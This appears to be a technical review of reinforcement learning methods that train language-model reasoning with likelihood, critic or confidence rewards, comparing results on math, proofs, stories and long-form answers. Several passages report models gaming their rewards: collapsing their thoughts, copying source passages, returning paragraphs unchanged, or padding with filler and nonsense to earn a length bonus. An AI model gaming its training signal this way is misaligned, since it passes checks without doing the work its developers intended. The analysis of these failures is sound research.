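In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta tested the rewards of VeriFree and JEPO, and one similar to RLPR's, on the same models and datasets. On short answers, likelihood rewards worked about as well as a reward for correctness. On long answers, the best ones matched SFT, but by then the models had almost stopped writing chains of thought.

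### Seven methods on four datasets

The comparison used two models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with 3 billion parameters and already trained to follow instructions. The short-answer data came from MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The long-answer data consisted of about 50,000 proofs from Numina and about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, which pairs general instructions with written responses.

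The seven methods were SFT without a chain of thought, RLVR, JEPO and four simpler likelihood rewards. One of these rewards is the probability of the whole answer, as in VeriFree, and another is the mean probability of the answer's tokens, as in RLPR. The other two are the answer's total log-probability and that total divided by the number of answer tokens. Dividing by length only changes how much weight each question gets.

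All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompt format, optimiser and learning rate, with a batch size of eight questions and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. The models wrote 32 thoughts per question for short answers and four for long ones. JEPO always used four, because its reward depends on the whole group of thoughts and is harder to compute efficiently for large groups. Only the short-answer runs used a KL penalty, which was small.

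Two choices affect the comparison. The verifier in the RLVR runs accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, so RLVR could not reward other correct wordings, as it usually can. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' derivation of the likelihood rewards also includes a term that trains the answer. RLPR lacks this term and clips negative rewards, so the mean-token-probability runs do not replicate RLPR exactly.

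None of the methods subtracts a no-thought baseline, but the baseline would cancel in these updates. The results for the log-probability reward therefore also apply to an information-gain reward.

### Similar accuracy, different confidence

These are the results for Llama on MATH with 32 thoughts per question. Success is the percentage of correct answers, either with greedy decoding or with answers sampled from the model's probabilities.

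| Training | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.13 | 10.77 | 67.29 |
| SFT, no thought | 14.43 | 10.00 | 2.63 |
| RLVR | 42.74 | 41.36 | 13.87 |
| Probability | 44.19 | 41.39 | 7.14 |
| Mean token probability | 43.95 | 38.38 | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.30 | 34.66 | 2.21 |
| Mean log-probability | 43.66 | 34.83 | 2.25 |

With greedy decoding, the five reinforcement learning methods score within 1.5 points of each other. With sampling, the log-probability reward scores well below RLVR, but its perplexity is far lower.

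An example can explain all three columns. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two one-token answers. On questions like this, its first choice is right 70 percent of the time and its second choice 30 percent. The model could give the answers probabilities that match these odds, or put nearly all its probability on the first choice.

| Probabilities of the two answers | Greedy success | Sampled success | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
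|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 70% | 58% | −0.61 | 1.84 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 70% | 69.6% | −1.39 | 4.01 |

Greedy decoding picks the model's first choice whether the model is overconfident or calibrated. Sampled answers are right more often when the model is overconfident, because a calibrated model would pick its second choice 30 percent of the time. The average probability the model assigns to the correct answer equals its success rate under sampling, so a probability reward favours overconfidence, while a log-probability reward favours calibration.

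The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. When the second answer is right, the honest model scores −1.20 nats and the overconfident one scores −4.61. Lowering the second answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce the log-probability reward by another 4.61 nats in those cases, but would change the probability reward by less than 0.01. A model trained on log-probability therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer.

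The perplexities above are based on a single thought per answer. This exaggerates the problem with the probability reward, because different thoughts can lead the model to different answers, each with high confidence. Averaging the answer's probability over 32 thoughts lowers perplexity from 2.21 to about 2.0 for the log-probability reward and from 7.14 to about 3.7 for the probability reward, which still does worse than SFT.

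Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran each short-answer experiment with two random seeds, which is enough to establish the large differences. In all four combinations of model and dataset, models trained with the log-probability reward score 7 to 13 points lower than those trained with RLVR when answers are sampled, and have much lower perplexity.

Two seeds are too few to rank the methods under greedy decoding. The researchers say that with 32 thoughts per question, every likelihood reward beats RLVR, but on DeepScaleR, Qwen scored 38.30 percent with RLVR and 37.92 with the log-probability reward. With four thoughts per question, RLVR beat the log-probability reward in three of the four combinations. The reported spread between seeds reaches 2.65 points, more than most of these gaps. The data do support the conclusion that training with the log-probability reward gives about the same accuracy as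 RLVR with a strict verifier.

JEPO did about as well as the plain log-probability reward under greedy decoding, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile. But under sampling, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher in all four combinations, as its formula would predict, since it penalizes a single bad thought less. Sampling may explain why the plain log-probability reward looked weak in the original JEPO experiments, because Tang and colleagues tested their models only on sampled answers.

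The comparison with SFT also shows that thoughts carry usable information about short answers. The log-probability reward beat SFT by 0.17 to 0.25 nats per answer token. SFT is a fairer baseline than a model that normally thinks but is made to answer immediately, because SFT trains the model to predict the answer without a thought.

### On long answers, the thoughts disappear

No program can mark the long answers, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well each model predicted reference answers held out of training. These are the results on proofs. Thought lengths include about five formatting tokens, so SFT has a listed length of 5.0 even though it uses no thought.

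| Training | Llama perplexity | Llama thought length | Qwen perplexity | Qwen thought length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474.0 | 3.27 | 225.6 |
| SFT, no thought | 3.04 | 5.0 | 2.77 | 5.0 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 469.6 | 3.27 | 225.2 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9.1 | 2.78 | 10.0 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9.1 | 2.77 | 5.3 |
| Mean log-probability | 3.06 | 9.0 | 2.78 | 9.0 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34.1 | 2.78 | 14.1 |

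The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward. Before training, Llama's average log-probability was about −1.29 nats per token. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁶, so the reward was practically zero whatever the chain of thought. On Alpaca, the probability reward had some effect, but not a useful one. Llama's perplexity rose from 3.85 to 4.84, and Qwen's fell only from 4.04 to 3.66, compared with 2.44 after SFT.

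The log-probability reward improved predictions, but it also led to chain-of-thought collapse: Llama's thoughts shrank from 474 tokens to 9.1, of which only about four are actual text. The same happened on Alpaca, where thoughts fell from 134 tokens to 14 for Llama and from 84 to 17 for Qwen, and perplexity again matched SFT. With so little text left in the thought, the policy-gradient term has almost nothing to train, and the remaining answer term is effectively SFT.

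The results of averaging over many thoughts support this reading. On MATH, using 32 thoughts instead of one noticeably improved the predicted probability of the answer, because different thoughts led to different predictions. On proofs, the log-probability model scored −1.1124 nats with either one thought or 32, so the remaining thoughts are either nearly identical or have no influence. Llama's advantage over SFT was 0.0003 nats per token, and Qwen was slightly behind.

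On long answers, mean token probability also reached nearly the same perplexity as SFT, despite the paper's claim that only log-probability performed well everywhere. Training with this reward made the chain of thought collapse too. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites the Meta comparison in warning that apparent gains from likelihood rewards may partly reflect shorter thoughts rather than better reasoning.

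The long-answer table gives one value per run and does not report the spread between seeds. The collapse is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it occurred with four different rewards on both models and both datasets. But the differences in perplexity between those rewards are too small to show which reward is best.

### Why the thoughts shrink

On short answers, the log-probability reward also shortened the thoughts at first, but their length later recovered. Qwen's thoughts on DeepScaleR ended at 533 tokens, up from 218 before training. RLVR and the probability reward caused no such dip. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer several hypotheses for these patterns but say they have no complete explanation.

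The best-supported explanation is that long thoughts initially make the answer harder to predict. To check this, the researchers had Llama write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems and calculated the correlation between a thought's length and its reward, both across all problems and within each problem. The within-problem correlation matters more for training, because the program compares a thought only with others for the same problem.

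On proofs, the overall correlation between the length of the thoughts and log-probability was slightly positive, but the average correlation within a problem was clearly negative. The two can differ if problems that prompt longer thoughts also have more predictable proofs. On MATH, both correlations were negative for log-probability. For the probability reward on MATH, the average correlation within a problem was slightly positive, and the thoughts did not shrink. In all three cases, the sign of the within-problem correlation matches whether the thoughts shrank.

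Before training, the model predicted a proof better directly after the question than after a thought of its own, so the average information gain was negative. Group-relative training still reinforces the thoughts in each group that worsen the prediction least. If those are the shortest ones, thoughts will gradually shrink during training.

This explains how the shrinking starts, but not why thoughts get longer again on MATH and stay short on proofs. Part of the reason may be that collapse is hard to reverse. Once all the thoughts in a group are short and nearly identical, their rewards are too similar for the policy-gradient term to reinforce much, while the answer term keeps training the model to answer after an almost empty thought. On MATH, the thoughts never became that short, so training could still reinforce the ones that helped.

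Another hypothesis concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions earned a reward. Each token of a thought is an action, so the update is noisier for long thoughts. Short thoughts might improve first and long ones catch up later, which would produce a dip and a recovery. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this should also affect the probability reward, which caused no dip. The hypothesis also doesn't explain the difference between datasets. Qwen's thoughts initially averaged 222 tokens on MATH and 226 on proofs, so credit assignment within the thought should have been about equally hard on both.

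Long thoughts can weaken the training signal in another way. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that as thoughts get longer, the probability of the reference answer often settles into a narrow range. The rewards in a group then become almost indistinguishable, which makes training unstable. The paper's method, which includes a penalty on unnecessarily long thoughts when this happens, beat the best previous verifier-free method by up to 4.0 percent on six of seven tests. The finding fits the idea that short thoughts are easier to learn from, but it concerns probability rewards, which caused no initial dip in thought length in Meta's short-answer experiments.

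The last hypothesis is that a long answer lets the model reason within the answer. A model performs computation in its internal layers for every token it processes, so it can do much more while writing a proof of several hundred tokens than while writing a short answer such as 408, for which it needs a written thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long, to see whether thoughts stop helping beyond some answer length.

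A simpler version of this explanation is that a proof is already written-out reasoning, and teacher forcing shows the model all the earlier lines when it predicts the next one. By the fifth line, the model has four correct lines in its context, which are probably more useful than its own draft. A thought could still help it choose the approach at the start, but that benefit would be spread over hundreds of tokens of notation and connecting phrases. Scoring only the first line of each proof might reveal it. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) moves slightly in this direction by weighting each token of the reference answer separately, but only in the term that trains the answer.

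### Attempts to keep the thoughts

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse in three ways. The most direct was a penalty for short thoughts, added to the reward:

penalty = c × min(|z| − l₀, 0)

Here |z| is the length of the thought and l₀ is a threshold, which they set to 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. Thoughts longer than the threshold receive no penalty. They chose c to offset the reward a model gained by shortening its thoughts during the first 40 steps. For example, if the reward rose by 20 nats while thoughts became 200 tokens shorter, c would be 0.1. With a threshold of 100, a 60-token thought would then lose 4 nats.

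The second remedy was a stronger KL penalty. Both penalties preserved longer thoughts on both long-answer datasets, but predictions of the reference answers got worse as the penalties became stronger. This is further evidence against credit assignment as the main cause, because if long thoughts only needed more time to improve, preserving them should have helped, at least in a long enough run.

The third remedy, a warm start, addressed the harm that thoughts initially do. The researchers collected thoughts from the original Llama and placed each one between its question and the reference proof. They then trained the model with SFT to predict only the proof. This got the model used to seeing a thought before the proof without changing how it wrote thoughts.

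When reinforcement learning began from this model, thoughts still became shorter but settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, so the initial harm does contribute to the collapse. But perplexity stayed close to that of SFT with the same amount of compute, so preventing the collapse did not make the thoughts measurably useful.

None of these remedies removed the answer term. Removing it would have prevented the model from improving by SFT alone, and RLP trains without it on ordinary text. On proofs, however, Tang and colleagues found that JEPO levelled off at a worse result without its answer term, so removing the term might protect the chain of thought but make the predictions worse.

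### Longer training and larger models

The main counter-evidence comes from the original JEPO experiments, in which JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than SFT with both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledge this and note that those runs were about ten times longer. The original runs also used a learning rate 25 times lower than in Meta's comparison, and each update used 128 proofs for the smaller model and 64 for the larger one, rather than eight. Larger batches and smaller steps make updates less noisy, which could give useful long thoughts time to emerge before short ones become dominant.

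The thoughts may not have caused JEPO's advantage. Tang and colleagues describe the thoughts on proofs as high-level outlines, which suggests that the thoughts did not disappear during training, but they do not report their length. JEPO also processes each proof four times, each time after a different thought, so it uses more computation than SFT per pass over the data, and the varied contexts might by themselves reduce overfitting. A useful control would replace the thoughts with irrelevant passages.

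In Meta's experiments with Llama on proofs, JEPO achieved the best log-probability. It also produced the longest thoughts, at 34 tokens, of any reward that improved the predictions. However, it beat SFT by only 0.0023 nats per token in a single run, and it had no such advantage with Qwen.

Experiments on 3-billion-parameter models can show that collapse happens under ordinary training settings even with the log-probability reward, but not that thoughts are useless for long answers. Collapse seems to start because the model's first thoughts make the reference harder to predict. A stronger model might write outlines that help from the beginning, which would make the correlation between thought length and reward weaker or even positive. A developer could measure this correlation on a larger model before starting a training run.

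### Shrinking thoughts in yes-or-no judgements

The chain of thought can also shrink under a reward that doesn't use likelihood. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied four tasks from Netflix's recommendation system. In each, a model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user's query breaks the sensitivity guidelines or whether a suggested title fits the request. The reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the label from human annotators and 0 otherwise.

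The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight responses per question. They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. Mistral improved on all four tasks. Qwen got worse on three, and its reported response length fell by slightly less than half, dropping sharply after about 70 steps. Dong, Gupta and colleagues describe the reasoning as collapsing towards zero, but the drop was much milder than the one on proofs.

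They explain that guessing the label directly improves faster than reasoning about it, so training suppresses the reasoning. On the query task, this lowered Qwen's score from 0.805 to 0.749, about what it had scored before training when it answered without reasoning (0.748). Part of the drop may occur because the reward counts every question equally, so a model can increase its reward by guessing the common label, even though this lowers its macro-F1.

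Dong, Gupta and colleagues then tried three additions to the reward. Qwen's results on two of the tasks are below, with approximate response lengths in tokens.

| Reward | Query sensitivity | Length | Title quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Correct label only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Plus a bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
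| Plus a penalty below 1,000 tokens | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Plus a bonus for length if the label is correct | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

The unlimited bonus led the model to repeat nonsense until it reached the maximum length. The penalty has the same form as the one in Meta's experiments and had a similar result. The model wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The successful version gives a bonus of 0.0002 per token, only for correct answers and only below 1,000 tokens, so the total bonus never exceeds 0.2.

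Length alone cannot explain that success, since the penalty produced responses of the same length. Once all responses are close to 1,000 tokens, the two rules distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The difference probably arises earlier, while the responses are growing. The penalty rewards any longer response, even if its answer is wrong, whereas the conditional bonus rewards longer responses only when their final answers are correct. The researchers did not examine whether the final answers depended on the reasoning, and they tested the additions only on Qwen.

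Proofs have no correct label to tie a length bonus to. A likelihood version of the bonus could apply only when a thought has positive information gain, so the no-thought baseline would affect training. But few thoughts might qualify at the start, because on average early thoughts make the proof less likely.

*OPERA* (2026) applies a similar condition to individual steps. It gives credit to a step that both contains a keyword associated with self-reflection and raises the log-probability of the reference response. It counts these steps and ignores the size of each rise, to keep the model from exploiting small fluctuations. But counting encourages longer thoughts. If the log-probability goes from −2.3 to −1.0, back to −1.5 and up to −1.0 again, the overall gain is 1.3 nats, the same as after the first step, but the count is two. A model could keep collecting credit by repeatedly introducing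 a doubt and resolving it. OPERA therefore normalises the total to discourage long, redundant thoughts.

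## Long-form writing: story chapters and open-ended answers

A novel chapter is a harder target than a proof because it runs to about 2,500 tokens, no program can check it, and two good versions may have almost no sentences in common. But published novels provide many reference chapters, so researchers can still compute a likelihood reward.

### A reward for plans

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model reads a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and then writes a detailed plan.

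The method uses two copies of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. One is the planner, which changes during training. The other is the generator, which stays frozen. The generator scores each plan, and after training it also writes the chapters that people judge. Gurung and Lapata call the score VR-CLI, short for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. It starts from the percentage by which a plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter:

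I = 100 × (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x))

Here x is the story material, a is the plan, y is the real chapter and PPL is perplexity. This is the information gain in another form. If the plan raises the log-probability of an n-token chapter by G nats, the perplexity with the plan is exp(−G/n) times the perplexity without it. A 2 percent drop in perplexity is therefore a gain of about 0.02 nats per token, or 50 nats over a 2,500-token chapter.

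Four bands turn the improvement into a reward.

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

With these thresholds, the no-thought baseline affects training. An empty plan gets no reward because it improves nothing, so the planner can't raise its reward by writing less when its plans do harm. But the planner also learns nothing from a group in which every plan does harm. In preliminary tests the average improvement was −0.06 percent, so Gurung and Lapata sampled 16 plans per chapter and adjusted the prompt to make a positive reward more likely.

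Freezing the generator rules out two explanations for a rising score that were possible in earlier systems. The generator can't memorise the chapters or become worse at predicting them without a plan.

### What readers thought of the chapters

The data came from 30 novels published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. Gurung and Lapata used 22 books for training, four for validation and four for testing, which gave 1,004 training chapters. For the human evaluation, they recruited people who work in creative writing and showed them pairs of generated chapters. Each comparison covered five chapters from each of the four test books, with one judgement per pair. The published percentages imply these counts for overall preference:

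| Trained planner compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Untrained planner | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| SFT on the chapters | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Gurung and Lapata describe their model as overwhelmingly preferred over all three alternatives. That is fair for SFT, which produced repetitive text after training on so few chapters. The comparison with the untrained planner, which isolates the effect of the reward, provides only weak evidence. Readers preferred the trained planner 11 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if they had no preference. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained planner beat having no plan by only nine judgements to eight.

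The judgements were also noisy. When three people judged the same pairs, their agreement was 0.21 for overall quality and 0.06 for use of language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The differences by genre rest on even less data. A book can count towards more than one genre.

| Genre | Improvement, untrained planner | Improvement, trained planner | Trained planner's wins over no plan |
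|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5 of 5 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4 of 10 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2 of 5 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6 of 10 |

The paper's abstract reports a stronger effect in science fiction and fantasy. The table doesn't support this for fantasy, where training added 0.61 points, the smallest gain of the four genres. Readers of the fantasy chapters preferred the trained planner in four judgements and no plan in four, with two ties. The science fiction result is striking, but all five chapters come from one novel, *The Mercy of Gods*.

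### What predicting one author's chapter proves

VR-CLI assumes that a generator more likely to produce the real chapter will also write better chapters. This assumption has some support, because readers in early tests almost always chose the real chapter over a generated one, so the reward at least favours writing that people like.

But this reward can give a good plan a low score because it differs from the author's. Suppose the synopsis says that a woman learns her brother is alive, and in the real chapter she learns it from a letter. A plan in which she meets him at a railway station might make a better scene, but it would lower the probability of words such as "envelope" and score below a dull plan that includes a letter. The problem is milder for short answers, where the alternatives differ only in wording. The synopsis reduces the problem by fixing the main events, but this leaves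 the planner less to decide.

The human judgements give no sign that this reward favours conventional plots, though it might be expected to, since such plots are right most often. On creativity, judges preferred the trained planner to no plan by 13 judgements to three.

Gurung and Lapata tested their assumption by comparing the improvement in perplexity with readers' preferences over 60 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.33, which is unlikely to be due to chance but accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the rankings. A higher score is therefore some evidence of a better chapter, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two plans.

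Planning may also explain only part of the improvement. The share of three-word sequences in the planner's reasoning that appeared word for word in the story material rose from 39 percent before training to 70 percent after. The planner had learned to copy passages. This can help a small generator, which may use a character note better when it appears just before the chapter than when it is buried in 6,000 tokens of background. In V-information terms, copying makes existing information more usable, but it is closer to taking notes than to inventing a plot. A useful control would give the generator relevant excerpts without a plan.

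### Tokens that depend on the thought

VR-CLI averages over every token of a chapter, including thousands that no plan could affect. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, using tasks with answers of a few hundred tokens. They released the method, DRO, in June 2025 and later expanded the experiments.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is ParaRev, where a model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. For one paragraph, they sampled 16 responses and ranked them by hand. In one thought, the model correctly noticed that a section of the paper had moved and adjusted the paragraph to match. In another, it gave up. The thought where it gave up scored higher when they summed the log-probabilities of the reference tokens, mainly because the better thought made the single token "2" less likely.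 Only three tokens in the reference had probabilities that varied much with the thought. Across their datasets, they estimate that such tokens usually make up 2 to 3 percent of a reference answer, and often less than 1 percent in legal contracts.

An invented example shows the effect. A patient with kidney disease asks about back pain, and the reference answer has 40 words:

"Back pain like yours usually settles within a few weeks. Because your kidneys are weak, take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. Keep moving as much as you comfortably can, and see your doctor if the pain gets worse or spreads."

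In this example, each word is one token. In a good thought, the model infers that the kidney disease rules out some painkillers. In a poor thought, it misses this but happens to use the same friendly tone as the reference.

| | After the good thought | After the poor thought |
|---|---|---|
| "kidneys" and "paracetamol" | 0.80 each | 0.10 each |
| The other 38 words | 0.60 each | 0.64 each |
| Plain mean | 0.610 | 0.613 |
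| Weighted mean, as in DRO | 0.618 | 0.590 |

The good thought makes the two important words eight times as likely, but the poor thought has the higher unweighted mean because it makes all the other words slightly more likely.

The problem grows with length. If the number of informative tokens stays fixed while the answer gets longer, their contribution to the mean falls as 1/t, where t is the total number of tokens. Random variation in the other tokens partly averages out, so the noise falls only as 1/√t. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore also falls as 1/√t, and making an answer four times as long halves it. If the other tokens tend to rise and fall together, their variation doesn't average out and the ratio falls as 1/t. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, cannot help because it rescales signal and noise equally.

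DRO finds the informative tokens by comparing thoughts. For each reference token j, it computes σⱼ, the standard deviation of the token's probability across the thoughts sampled for the same question. The reward of a thought is then a weighted mean:

r = Σ wⱼ × clip(pⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(ωσⱼ) / Σ exp(ωσₖ)

Here pⱼ is the token's probability after the thought, and ω sets how strongly the reward emphasises variable tokens. Clipping keeps each probability between roughly 0.05 and 0.85, so small changes in the probabilities of near-certain or near-impossible tokens have no effect.

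Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues set ω between 1 and 2, which makes the weighting gentler than their description suggests. The standard deviation of a probability can hardly exceed 0.5, so even with ω at 2, no token gets much more than 2.7 times the weight of a token whose probability is constant. In the invented example, the two key words' share of the total weight rises from 5 to 9 percent, which is enough to reverse the ranking. But this weighting would not let a single informative token outweigh hundreds of noisy ones.

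They use probabilities rather than log-probabilities because the logarithm is sensitive to very unlikely tokens. In the invented example, the total log-probability would favour the good thought by 1.7 nats, but a further drop in the probability of a single already unlikely word could outweigh that.

### Filtering questions and rejecting bad groups

The same measure of variation selects the training data. Before training, the program samples thoughts for every question and averages the standard deviations of the 10 percent of reference tokens that vary most. It keeps the questions with the highest averages and a few hard cases. This left 18 percent of ParaRev and 16 percent of RaR-Medicine, a set of medical questions. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report that training on the unfiltered sets made the model collapse. Replacing their filter with RLPR's, which averages over all tokens, lowered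 the win rate on ParaRev from 59.8 to 58.6 percent.

Even the weighted reward failed on ParaRev in some runs. The model began returning paragraphs unchanged but still earned high rewards, probably because a revised paragraph repeats most of the original, so a thought that recommends no changes predicts most of the reference well.

DRO therefore has the starting model write a few yes-or-no criteria for each question and check that the reference answer meets them. During training, the program skips a whole group of responses if no response meets one of the criteria, or if any response in the top quarter by reward meets fewer than 60 percent of them. Adding a score based on the criteria to the reward instead worked worse and did not prevent the collapse. DRO thus needs a model to judge responses, which likelihood rewards were supposed to make unnecessary, but it uses the judgments only to choose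 which groups to train on.

### Results of DRO

The experiments used Qwen3-14B, except on FinQA, a set of financial questions with short numerical answers, where they used a 7-billion-parameter model. For the first two datasets, the figures are the percentage of comparisons in which a language model judge preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's. ContractNLI, a legal task, is scored by macro-F1, and FinQA is scored by the percentage of correct answers.

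| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| DRO's weighted reward alone | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Full DRO | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

(The paper labels the second row VeriFree, but VeriFree's reward is the probability of the whole answer.)

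On ParaRev, the weighted reward scores 3.5 points higher than the mean token probability, with 0.8 points coming from clipping and 2.7 from the weights. The criteria and the filter add another 5.9 points, so most of DRO's lead comes from choosing what to train on. The weighting also speeds up learning. On ParaRev, it took 96 steps to reach the level that the plain mean reached after 288. On FinQA, where answers have few tokens and most of them matter, the weights made little difference, and an ordinary correctness reward scored 69.0 percent, slightly higher than full DRO.

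SFT on the reference answers won only 43.1 percent of comparisons on ParaRev and 49.7 percent on RaR-Medicine. By contrast, SFT matched the best likelihood rewards on long answers in Meta's comparison, which measured how well the models predicted the reference answers rather than the quality of their own answers.

The thoughts did not collapse either. DRO's responses, including the reasoning, grew from about 900 to 1,900 tokens on ParaRev and from 800 to 1,200 on RaR-Medicine, though they shortened from 2,700 to 1,900 on ContractNLI. The reasoning of Gurung and Lapata's 7-billion-parameter planner stayed at nearly 800 words. Neither method has a term that trains the model directly on the reference answer, so neither can improve by turning into SFT. The lack of collapse fits the suspicion that such a term helps make collapse permanent, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove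 it.

### Gains from style and format

A thought can raise the probability of a reference by matching the reference's tone, tense or layout. DRO's weights don't prevent this, because σⱼ measures how much a token depends on the thought, whatever the reason. If half the thoughts lead the model to expect bullet points and the reference uses them, the probabilities of the bullet tokens will vary a lot across thoughts, and those tokens will receive extra weight. Clipping removes only the style tokens that are unlikely after every thought.

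Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues checked for surface matching using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference's wording an answer reproduces in the same order. On ParaRev, the score rose from 56.4 before training to 61.7 after DRO. A model trained to maximise ROUGE-L itself reached 77.2 but won only 40.8 percent of comparisons with the untrained model. Copying the wording was therefore not enough to make the judge prefer an answer, and the DRO-trained model did relatively little of it. ROUGE-L does not measure tone or layout, which an answer can share with the reference while using different words.

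When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the references in place of human experts, DRO still won 57.4 percent of comparisons on ParaRev, down from 63.7, so the gains don't depend entirely on matching the experts' style. But on HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained on RaR-Medicine improved only from 48.7 to 49.3. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues say that the model was already strong there. Part of the larger gain on RaR-Medicine may also have come from learning what its reference answers look like, since the judge has the reference when it compares two answers.

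In the story experiments, chapters generated with and without a trained plan had similar lengths and vocabularies, so readers probably weren't responding to length. This doesn't explain the plans' scores, and both sample plans that Gurung and Lapata print for the 7-billion-parameter model have obvious flaws. The one from before training repeats an unfilled citation template many times before it reaches a coherent outline, yet it still improves the prediction by 1.50 percent. The one from after training improves it by 2.58 percent, enough for the full reward, but it describes events from the end of the novel and finishes by repeatedly announcing that the chapter closes "with a sense of closure".

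*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) modifies the VR-CLI reward to penalize a plan for also making a random chapter from another book more likely. Suppose a plan gains 0.020 nats per token on the real chapter and 0.015 on the random one. If the two count equally, only 0.005 remains, because most of the gain came from something that suits any novel, such as a remark that the chapter is interesting. The penalty can't detect a plan that merely reproduces features found throughout the book, such as the narrator's voice or the characters' names. Using another chapter from the same book for the comparison would be a stricter test.

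### A trained critic in place of a likelihood

The same data, questions with one good answer each, can also train a model without a likelihood score. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), released in November 2025 and presented at ICML 2026, introduced one such method, called RARO. One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons and writes an answer. As the critic, it is given that answer and the expert's, and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. In a tie, each receives a reward between 0 and 1, which the developers choose.

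Like JEPO, RARO aims to maximise the probability of the expert's answer averaged over all thoughts. Cai and colleagues show that one can pursue this goal without a lower bound by alternating between learning a reward function that scores expert answers above the policy's current answers and training the policy on that reward.

The first version showed the critic one answer at a time. As the policy approached the expert's level, the critic's verdicts became random, which made training unstable. Showing the critic both answers and allowing ties reduced this problem. The program also keeps old answers and mixes them into the critic's training so that it can still detect mistakes it learned to spot earlier.

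RARO's critic judges the answer the model wrote, so a different poem, or a different route to the same result, can earn full reward. Cai and colleagues report that RARO beat the best methods without a verifier by 13.7 percent on Countdown, a number puzzle, by 8.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems and by 19.1 percent in win rate on poetry. GPT-5 judged the poems, so human readers might not agree with the poetry result.

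Style matters here too, because the easiest way to recognise an expert's poem may be a superficial clue, such as its length or lack of stock phrases. Once the policy learns to imitate that feature, the critic needs another difference to tell the answers apart, which may be one of substance. A likelihood formula can't adapt in this way. However, the critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer even when the policy's is better, so RARO, like VR-CLI, is limited by treating the human text as the best possible answer.

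## Training with no reference answer: confidence and entropy rewards

RARO's critic and the likelihood rewards compare the model's work with a reference text, which a person usually wrote. In 2025, two research groups trained models on questions alone, using the model's confidence in its own response as the reward. Accuracy rose on several mathematics tests. But in other experiments accuracy also rose when the reward was random, so it's hard to say what models learned from the confidence rewards.

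### Change without direction

Without a reference answer, a program can still compare the model's predictions with and without a thought, but only by how much they differ or how certain they are. Suppose that before thinking about 17 × 24, the model considers ten answers equally likely, including 408 and 398. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is 2.30 nats when ten answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain. In this hypothetical table, each thought moves most of the probability to one answer, and the other nine share the rest equally.

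| Thought | Probability of 408 | Probability of 398 | Fall in entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct derivation | 0.80 | 0.022 | 1.36 | 2.08 |
| Derivation with a slip | 0.022 | 0.80 | 1.36 | −1.50 |
| "The answer is 398" | 0.006 | 0.95 | 1.99 | −2.89 |

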